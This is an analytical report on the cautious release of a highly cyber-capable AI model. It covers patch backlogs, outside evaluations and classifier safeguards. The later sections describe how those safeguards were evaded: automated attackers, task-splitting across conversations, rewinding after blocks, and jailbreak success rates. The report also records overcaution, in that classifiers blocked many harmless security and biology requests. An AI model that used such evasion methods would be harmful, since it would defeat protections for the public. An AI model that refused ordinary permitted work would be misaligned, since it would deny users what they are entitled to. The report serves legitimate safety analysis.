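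The Chinese developer Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview with GLM-5.3, which it launched by mid-August. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where Z.ai cannot monitor or withdraw it. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete exploits for the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

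Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it confirmed the company's forecast and reflected badly on a competitor. But outsiders also found GLM-5.3 very capable. In an experiment listed in its *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gave the model Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

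Epoch AI's overall estimate is more cautious. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. If we count back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at exploiting browsers but still trail it in cybersecurity overall.

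Anthropic's warning about missing safeguards was partly right. OpenAI delayed Astra in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI then released Astra with safeguards and reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai also took some care, giving vetted security partners two weeks to examine the model before anyone could download it. This did little to stop later misuse, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

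So one company had overtaken Mythos Preview and another had come close before the six months were up. That was still fewer than the "many" companies Anthropic had forecast. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on an Anthropic exploit test, while GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. The forecast period runs until June 2027, so the forecast could still come true in full.

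The forecast was reasonable when Anthropic made it. On 29 May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump.

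Even if accurate, the forecast explains only part of Anthropic's hurry. If attackers will soon have a similar model from someone else, Anthropic prevents less harm by withholding its own. But in June attackers could not yet download GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's model would have been just as dangerous once they could. The forecast supports a quick release only if the release helps defenders or the safeguards keep attackers from gaining much.

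### Defenders outside Project Glasswing

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it did not explain how it arrived at this number. Project Glasswing was then growing to about 200 members, so by Anthropic's estimate it would reach at most one in a thousand of them. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these members could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains one useful program would have struggled to qualify by that standard.

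Anthropic mentioned this need just before its work on a general release, which suggests that it saw the release as a way to meet the need. But when users asked Fable 5 to find and exploit flaws, it usually passed the request to Opus 4.8, which defenders could already use. In August, Axios reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading labs' models.

Fable 5 could help defenders indirectly. Anthropic had suggested using Mythos-class models to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent many memory errors, and better programming ability should help with this. Fable 5 could also help developers write new code with fewer mistakes. These benefits depend on the safeguards classifying such work as harmless, and they would take time, while the immediate shortage was of people to check and fix the flaws already found.

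Anthropic could also have helped many more defenders by vetting them for access, without a general release. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, proposed wider access for academics and specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. They thought Mythos Preview was probably weakest on such unusual software when working alone, but that an attacker who knew the field could guide it. Even fifty well-chosen companies could not supply all the expertise that defenders needed.

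Anthropic planned something similar, saying on 2 June that it would enlarge the Cyber Verification Program to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. The need for more defenders is therefore a good argument for expanding vetted access quickly, but a much weaker one for giving every customer a version that blocks most hacking requests.

### Uses outside security

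Such a version makes sense if most of the model's value lies elsewhere. At the June launch, Anthropic said its goal was to bring advanced AI "to as many users as possible, as quickly and as safely as we can". It reported that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8. By that measure, the safeguards had little effect on most customers.

Anthropic gave impressive examples of what Fable 5 could do. The payments company Stripe used it to make a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. Fable 5 also had the highest score of any model on a test of financial reasoning by the software firm Hebbia. These results came from customers with early access, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish, so they are weak evidence of what an average customer would gain.

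The scientific examples are a weaker argument for a general release. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred the model's molecular biology ideas to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. But Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so ordinary customers could not use it for much of this work. Anthropic planned to give selected researchers access without those safeguards.

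The argument for releasing the models quickly to programmers and office workers is that, if the safeguards work, each week of delay deprives them of a useful tool without protecting anyone. Anthropic had already included uses beyond cybersecurity in its "eventual goal" in April, before it had announced any schedule, so it did not invent this argument to defend the June launch.

### What OpenAI already offered

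By late May, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, whose hacking skills were close to those of Mythos Preview. Axios reported that OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public version. Vetted defenders could get less restricted versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through a programme called Trusted Access.

AISI tested both companies' models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Axios reported on 5 May that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3. Ten runs are too few to show which model is better at it, but no earlier model had completed it at all. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking puzzles. Axios concluded that the head start Anthropic had promised defenders was "disappearing faster than expected".

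A newer version of Mythos Preview widened the gap when AISI tested it later. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 for GPT-5.5, and solved a second simulation that no model had solved before. On six tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit on how much text the model could process.

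Mythos Preview also seems to have kept a lead in writing exploits. On 22 May Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on two academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose development Anthropic had supported. Overall, OpenAI was close behind by late May. It had reached that point within weeks of an announcement in which Anthropic said it expected a lead of at least six months.

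OpenAI was also looking for government customers. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April that the company was approaching federal, state and foreign offices about GPT-5.4-Cyber, one of its less restricted models, while the White House was still negotiating access to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI therefore already had the arrangement that Anthropic adopted in June, with a safeguarded model for everyone and a version with looser safeguards for vetted defenders. Anthropic was keeping its best model from ordinary customers while its main rival sold them a comparable one. It is reasonable to infer that this affected Anthropic's timing, but the company has not said so.

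Competition also strengthens Anthropic's argument about the spread of similar models. Anyone who could defeat GPT-5.5's guardrails in May would already have had much of Mythos Preview's capability. Withholding a Mythos-class model therefore protected the public less than it had in early April, and it hurt Anthropic's business more.

### The funding round and the share listing

Anthropic announced its $65 billion funding round on the same day as its plan for Mythos-class models. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both discussing going public as soon as the fall. Around 1 June, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing, which lets regulators review its documents before the public sees them.

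The funding round is a poor explanation for the plan, despite the suggestive timing. Investors usually settle a price before a company announces the deal, so a few sentences in a blog post on the day of the announcement are unlikely to have raised it. Anthropic may have told investors about the plan earlier, but nothing public shows this. The listing is a more plausible influence because it was still ahead. Without a wide release, investors would be judging a company whose best product most customers could not buy.

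The revenue at stake was large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning a year's sales at the current rate, above $65 billion in August. It attributes the growth to coding and to tasks that AI carries out by itself, which are also Fable 5's main strengths. At that rate, the $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing equals a little over half a day's sales. However, the revenue figure dates from almost three months after the plan and may include sales of Fable 5, so it is a better guide to the size of the market than to what Anthropic expected in May.

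An upcoming stock market listing also gave Anthropic a reason to be careful. If criminals had used Fable 5 in a major attack that summer, the company would have had to explain it to investors as well as the public. Anthropic therefore had commercial reasons both to release quickly and to make its safeguards strong enough to avoid an early disaster.

### Computing capacity

Another explanation is that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because it did not have enough computers to serve it to everyone, and gave safety as a more flattering reason. Prices at the June launch are some evidence of a computer shortage in April. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. It charged the same for Mythos 5, so the cut did not depend on the extra safeguards. The new model may have cost less to run, which would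 have made a wide release easier. But Anthropic has not published its costs, and it may have cut the price to win customers.

The rules for subscribers are clearer evidence. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June. After that, it said, subscribers would have to pay for their use until it had "sufficient capacity" to restore the model to subscriptions. Developers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. This difference makes sense if computing power was short, because paying by the token gives customers a reason to use less, while a fixed subscription fee does not.

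Anthropic was therefore short of capacity in June, and probably in April too. But in June it dealt with the shortage by charging for use, and it could have done the same in April. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic vetted its partners and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. A company that only needed to limit demand could have sold access to whoever paid most, for any purpose. The shortage may have made it easier for Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, since it gave up fewer sales, but there is no good evidence that the shortage was the main reason.

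### Why a commercial motive does not settle the question of safety

These motives are compatible. Anthropic's managers could sincerely believe that similar models were about to spread and that customers would benefit from Fable 5, and also want to keep up with OpenAI before a share listing. Some of the motives also reinforce each other, because a rival's progress makes withholding a model both less useful for safety and more expensive for the company.

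A wish for profit also doesn't show that the release was unsafe. Safeguards can hold or fail whether a company releases a model for money or out of concern for defenders. The danger depends on how often attackers could get past the safeguards, what they would gain, and whether they could already get it elsewhere.

The motive affects how far outsiders should trust Anthropic's own judgement of its safeguards, because the company stood to earn a great deal if it found them strong enough. Schneier and Lie had made a similar point in April, when Anthropic had chosen to hold a model back. They thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but did not want any private company to make such decisions alone. They asked for independent audits and for companies to publish more test results, which they said could be done without making powerful models widely available.

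Anthropic's behaviour in June does not show which motive mattered most. Its broad safeguards blocked many harmless security and biology requests, which annoyed paying customers, and a company interested only in sales might have avoided that. But the safeguards also let Anthropic launch Fable 5, and start selling it, sooner.

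## Had the danger behind the restriction passed by late May?

The danger had not passed when Anthropic announced its plan on 28 May. The company had restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software first, but by late May maintainers had fixed only about 2% of the serious flaws that the model had probably found in open-source code. Outside tests also supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at writing exploits. It is less clear that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws.

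### How much defenders had repaired

The most detailed figures are for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. If the unchecked ones are similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

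Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. That is about 14% of those reported and about 2% of the projected 3,900. Most of the backlog had not reached maintainers. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but not yet reported them, and nobody had checked about 4,450 others that the model rated as serious.

The share of flaws known to be patched is even lower when minor ones are included. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to the company's public totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

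Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period. Anthropic was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers also had more work than they could handle. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

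Later figures suggest that the shortage of time and people was the main problem. When Anthropic (2026) updated its dashboard on 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the May reports would still have had no known patch, long after the 90 days were up. Some of the May reports did not need a patch, though, because 1,129 of them were findings that Anthropic had sent unchecked at maintainers' request.

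Unchecked reports can waste a lot of a maintainer's time. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 of them did not describe vulnerabilities, and he confirmed only six, all of low severity. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* had noted in June that the rate of security reports to curl had already doubled in a year.

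VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted even fewer repairs than Anthropic did, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. The ledger covers about a fifth of the findings and Anthropic updates it infrequently, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck also found that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Part of that jump may be bookkeeping, but it suggests that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. That is good news if those people were defenders who fixed the flaws, but it also means that attackers could find them without Anthropic's list.

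### Why companies repaired their own code faster

Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed, so their patch rate can't be compared with that of open-source projects. But companies appear to have moved much faster on their own products. The security firm Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into its latest release. Customers of Claude Security, using the weaker Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

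Anthropic said those customers moved quickly because they were fixing their own code. A company can give its engineers access to the findings and tell them to drop other work. Someone who finds a flaw in open-source code usually has to report it privately to a volunteer, who may have a different full-time job.

Firefox is a useful case because it is open source but has a paid staff. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reported that the browser's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. This suggests that the number of available engineers matters more than whether the code is public. Project Glasswing did relatively little about the shortage of engineers, since nearly all of Anthropic's support was credits for using the model.

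### The time between a patch and its installation

Even after maintainers released a patch, attackers could study it to find the flaw and target users who had not yet installed it. In June Anthropic published a test of how quickly its models could turn patches into attacks. It gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model produced 8 exploits that could run an attacker's code. The first was ready within an hour of the patch going live, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired browser. The Decoder reported that the 8 exploits took about twelve hours and that Opus 4.8 produced only two. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox tests, a real attacker would usually have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

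The Windows results are more worrying. Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from patches to the Windows kernel, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code. According to SecurityWeek, the exploits cost about $2,000 each, and the model would have finished all eight before any Windows devices had received the update. A patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed devices. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker would still have to do further work to turn such an exploit into a real campaign.

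A release without good safeguards would therefore have been especially risky while Project Glasswing was prompting companies to publish several times as many patches as usual.

### What outside tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most direct outside tests of whether Mythos Preview could carry out an attack. In one set of exercises, a model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

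These exercises test single skills, whereas AISI's simulated networks require a model to combine many. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps. The older Opus 4.6, the next best model in that test, averaged 16 and never finished. On the second network, Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck, and the later one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

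Both networks were easier than many real ones. AISI gave the model network access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. This is somewhat reassuring for a large bank, but much less so for a small company with nobody watching its network.

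Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws. With Opus 4.6, the Firefox team had fixed 22 security bugs in one version of the browser. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that an early version of Mythos Preview had led to 271 fixes in another version. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that humans could discover and the model could not, though it had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found.

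Mozilla credits the twelvefold increase to both better models and better techniques, and did not publish a comparison that separates them. The 22 bugs came from a first collaboration with Anthropic, and afterwards Mozilla built its own system for running models on its code. The system gave each copy of the model a place to look, had it write a test to trigger the suspected bug, and discarded any bug it could not reproduce. Even with Opus 4.6, the system found many unknown flaws.

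Mozilla also rates a bug's severity from the way the program crashes, usually without building an exploit to check, so a high rating doesn't mean that someone could break into Firefox with that bug. Most of these bugs would have been useless to an attacker without others to chain them with. Some older defences also worked well. Mozilla saw in its logs that the model had tried many times to escape the sandbox by a method researchers had used in the past. Those attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to prevent it.

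### Whether smaller models could do the same

The security company AISLE made the best-known attempt to show that Mythos Preview was less special than it seemed. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller, cheaper models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found the FreeBSD flaw, in which the system copies network data into a memory space too small for it.

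The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. To find it, a model has to detect that a comparison between two numbers gives the wrong answer when they are extremely far apart. One of the eight models found the whole problem and another found part of it. A third, which had done very well on FreeBSD, classified the code as secure.

AISLE gave the smaller models a far easier task than Mythos Preview's. It picked out the relevant code and explained some of the context, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole projects. AISLE did not ask the models to build working exploits, but it did ask how they would get round one obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, which needs over 1,000 bytes of instructions when the flaw leaves room for about 300. Mythos Preview had split the instructions across 15 separate requests. None of the smaller models proposed this, though some suggested other approaches that AISLE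 found plausible but did not test.

In a follow-up test, AISLE showed six of the models the FreeBSD code after its repair, and only one recognised in all three runs that it was now safe. This weakness is more practical, because a model that reports flaws in safe code creates more work for the people who are already the bottleneck. Fort accepts this and argues that a well-designed system around the model can catch such errors. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

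AISLE later answered part of the objection about preselected code in *System Over Model*, which describes a tool that uses small models to scan an entire codebase. The tool found the FreeBSD flaw again, which is good evidence that small, cheap models can find some serious flaws without someone first selecting the code. But FreeBSD was the easy case, and the result doesn't show whether these models can write exploits.

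### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

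Epoch AI also explained why some people had thought the two models were equally good. Some early tests used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing partners received in April. Other tests were too easy to show a difference between the models. The gap became clear on newer, harder tests of exploit writing.

Epoch AI reached a more cautious conclusion about finding flaws. It found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. It is unclear how much of this rise is due to Mythos Preview, because Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

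The results from curl support that doubt. Several AI tools had already scanned its code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. When Mythos Preview scanned it in the spring, it found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four problems that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. The maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Still, curl is a poor guide to the thousands of programs that nobody has searched so thoroughly.

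Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check reports, and Glasswing was short of that time. Overall, Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that if they became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

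### Were the early fears exaggerated?

Many security practitioners thought the danger had passed by late May. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers had overreacted to it. A researcher with early access said AI had "for months if not years" been finding more bugs than people could deal with. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that criminals were already very effective without AI. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said the results still depended on people who could direct the models and check their work.

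Some experts objected to the restriction. In The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, the security researcher Gary McGraw said that the technology was "not too dangerous to release" and that hoarding it did not solve the real problem. Pavel Gurvich, head of the security company Tenzai, complained that outsiders could not assess Anthropic's bold claims. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for such risks, admitted that nobody really knew the best way to release a model like this.

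Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), writing on 8 June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. In April he had called the 271 Firefox fixes "an extraordinary number". He also found something "fishy" in Anthropic's figures and criticised the company for withholding the details. That criticism is fair, but the missing data also make his flat denial hard to justify. The public evidence leaves the size of the improvement uncertain.

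The sceptics have good grounds for saying that AI could find plenty of serious flaws before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had said the same about Opus 4.6. But this does not address the concern about exploits, where the independent evidence mostly supports Anthropic. The researcher who played down the novelty also said that Mythos found more flaws than earlier models with less detailed instructions, which makes it more useful to people with little skill. A model that turns bugs into attacks is also a bigger problem for defenders if they already had more bugs than they could fix.

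The damage that a release without safeguards would have done is harder to estimate. No wave of attacks followed the April announcement, but attackers did not have the model, so this is only weak evidence that the model was harmless. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. That suggests publishing the flaws did little harm, but it does not show what criminals could have done with the model itself, especially with the thousands of flaws that Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

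### What had changed by 28 May

Some conditions for a safe release had improved. Large software companies had had seven weeks to search their own products, and Mozilla at least had made repairs on a large scale. Anthropic had begun offering other security teams the code-scanning tools it had developed for Mythos Preview, for use with its public models. Withholding the model also achieved less now that OpenAI was selling a close rival.

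But most of the serious flaws in open-source code were still there, and organisations still needed days or weeks to install patches. Organisations outside Project Glasswing had not been able to use the model on their own systems. The model was also no less dangerous. Anthropic had learned more about its abilities since April, and the new tests mostly confirmed the company's concern about exploits.

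This made the safeguards much more important. If maintainers had fixed nearly all the flaws and users had installed the patches, someone who got past the safeguards would have had much less to attack. In late May, thousands of serious flaws remained, and a Mythos-class model could find all of them, since one already had. The safeguards only made these flaws harder to exploit with one company's model, whereas repairs would have protected people from attackers using any model.

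A slightly longer delay would not have solved this problem. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic learned of about 530 more patches but reported about 3,500 more flaws, so if it had waited for maintainers to clear the backlog, it would still have been waiting in November. To release a Mythos-class model safely within weeks, it needed safeguards that could stop attackers from using it on unfixed flaws.

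## What safeguards did the plan depend on, and how well did they work?

The plan depended mainly on classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask a model and what it produces. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped nearly all straightforward hacking requests to Fable 5, and expert testers needed hours or days to get around them. Several testers got some forbidden help, but nobody is known to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifiers also sent many harmless requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic spent the following months reducing this.

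### What happened to a request

A simple detector called a probe screened all traffic to Fable 5 by examining the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passed anything suspicious to a second language model, which used the conversation and the probe's result to decide whether to block it. Anthropic presumably put the probe first because running a second language model on every conversation would be expensive.

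To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and modified them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from its automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks the model carries out by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

If the classifiers blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it in most products, and Anthropic told the user. This is called fallback. Opus 4.8 had its own cyber safeguards, so a user who asked for an exploit would probably not get one from either model. But a user who set off the classifiers by accident, perhaps with a question about network settings, would usually still get a good answer. Fallback also applied to biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

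Anthropic initially planned one exception to informing users. For a narrow set of requests about building advanced AI models, it would make Fable 5 less helpful without saying so. After heavy criticism, it dropped the exception within two days, and those requests now also fall back openly to an Opus model.

Informing users is fairer to them, but it also helps attackers, who learn immediately that an attempt has failed and can try again with different wording.

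To counter persistent attackers, Anthropic planned to store all traffic from Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers and people using the models through other companies' platforms. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces and send them in separate conversations, so the classifiers are unlikely to block any one of them. Anthropic is more likely to notice the pattern if it can review the requests together later. It can then close the account or retrain the classifiers, though it can't take back help the attacker has already received.

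Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed business customers to an Anthropic white paper on when the company keeps data for longer. Some customers later received exemptions, and Anthropic planned to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

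### Why dual use makes precision hard

Security work is dual use, so judging a request often requires knowing who is asking and whether they have permission, and a classifier usually can't verify either. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. Opus 4.8 has a similar but looser policy.

| Category | Examples | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 in July |
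|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, computer worms, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Blocked unless the user is vetted | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allowed | Often blocked |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allowed | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

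Requests to find vulnerabilities are especially hard to classify. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find, but did not object in principle to it finding easier ones. However, it is hard to know how difficult a flaw is to find before someone has found it. Two users can submit similar code with the same question, and only one of the files may contain a flaw that every other model would have missed.

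The right answer also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A model that revealed the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have given an attacker something extremely valuable, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

In biology, legitimate and harmful questions can also look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone trying to make a poison might ask questions similar to theirs.

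If a classifier can't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, its developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. Anthropic chose a large safety margin for Fable 5, accepting that it would block more harmless requests. The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous, while more harmful requests stay blocked.

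### The trial on Opus models

The trial on Opus models that Anthropic had planned in April gave it about six weeks of experience with real users by late May.

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic reported that safeguards cut the model's success rate at reproducing 1,507 known flaws from 78.8% to 1.0%. For the earlier Opus 4.7, safeguards had cut the rate from 73.1% to 7.1%.

Anthropic labels these "Tier-3" safeguards and calls them the default in another chart's caption. This is a little puzzling because the company also says Opus 4.8 does not block vulnerability detection by default. The likely explanation is that reproducing a flaw requires writing an input that triggers it, which is closer to writing an exploit than to pointing out a mistake in the code. So the 1.0% doesn't mean Opus 4.8 refused nearly all work on vulnerabilities.

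A different test supports this reading. When Opus 4.8 had to find a flaw itself in fully patched software, it got far enough to overwrite memory it should not have been able to access in 18.1% of cases without safeguards and 4.9% with them. The safeguards therefore eliminated about 73% of successes when the model had to search for a flaw, compared with about 99% when it was given a description of one.

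These tests measure what happens when someone simply gives the model a task. The automated attacker that got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of short hacking tasks behaved more like a determined user. Anthropic built it from a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards and gave it up to 400 turns, in which it could go back and try again after being blocked or break the task into smaller pieces. It got the ordinary Opus 4.7, with default safeguards on, to complete 73% of the tasks.

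With the stronger safeguards on Fable 5, the automated attacker completed only 5% of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't consider this a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and could have had innocent purposes. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. This makes the test a fair measure of the safeguards, but it doesn't show how well they prevent misuse of the more advanced abilities that only Mythos-class models have. A skilled person or a model stronger than Opus 4.7 might also have completed more of the tasks.

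### Tests without attempts to evade the safeguards

At the June launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tests. The company ran these tests itself and did not try to evade the safeguards, so they measured protection against people who ask openly for help with an attack and did not measure resistance to jailbreaks. Fable 5 was also set to block requests during the tests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Ordinary users could still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

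According to the system card, in a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A turn is one step of the model's work, and each attempt could last up to 300 turns. Because the classifiers often needed many turns to detect an attack, an attacker who could get something valuable in the first few, or who kept starting new conversations, might have avoided them.

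An external partner that Anthropic does not name tested Fable 5 with single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This shows that an attacker could not simply copy a method from the internet. But AISI soon developed a new method that got answers to questions of this kind.

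### Expert attempts to break the safeguards

Anthropic also offered rewards for jailbreaks in a contest held with Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. At the launch, it said that "over 1,000 hours" of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. That is true as far as anyone knows, but the system card makes the result less impressive.

Most of that effort went into the public contest on Opus 4.8, not into attacks on Fable 5. The two models used the same classifier but different probes, because a probe has to be trained for each model. Anthropic estimated the hours from the roughly 100,000 attempts it received, which works out to about 36 seconds per attempt, so many must have been quick variations on the same idea. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task, one of the simpler ones in the set.

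A separate private contest did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Participants in both contests had to use a set interface, which limited how much they could automate their attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind conversations, and so could a criminal with a program and a stolen payment card.

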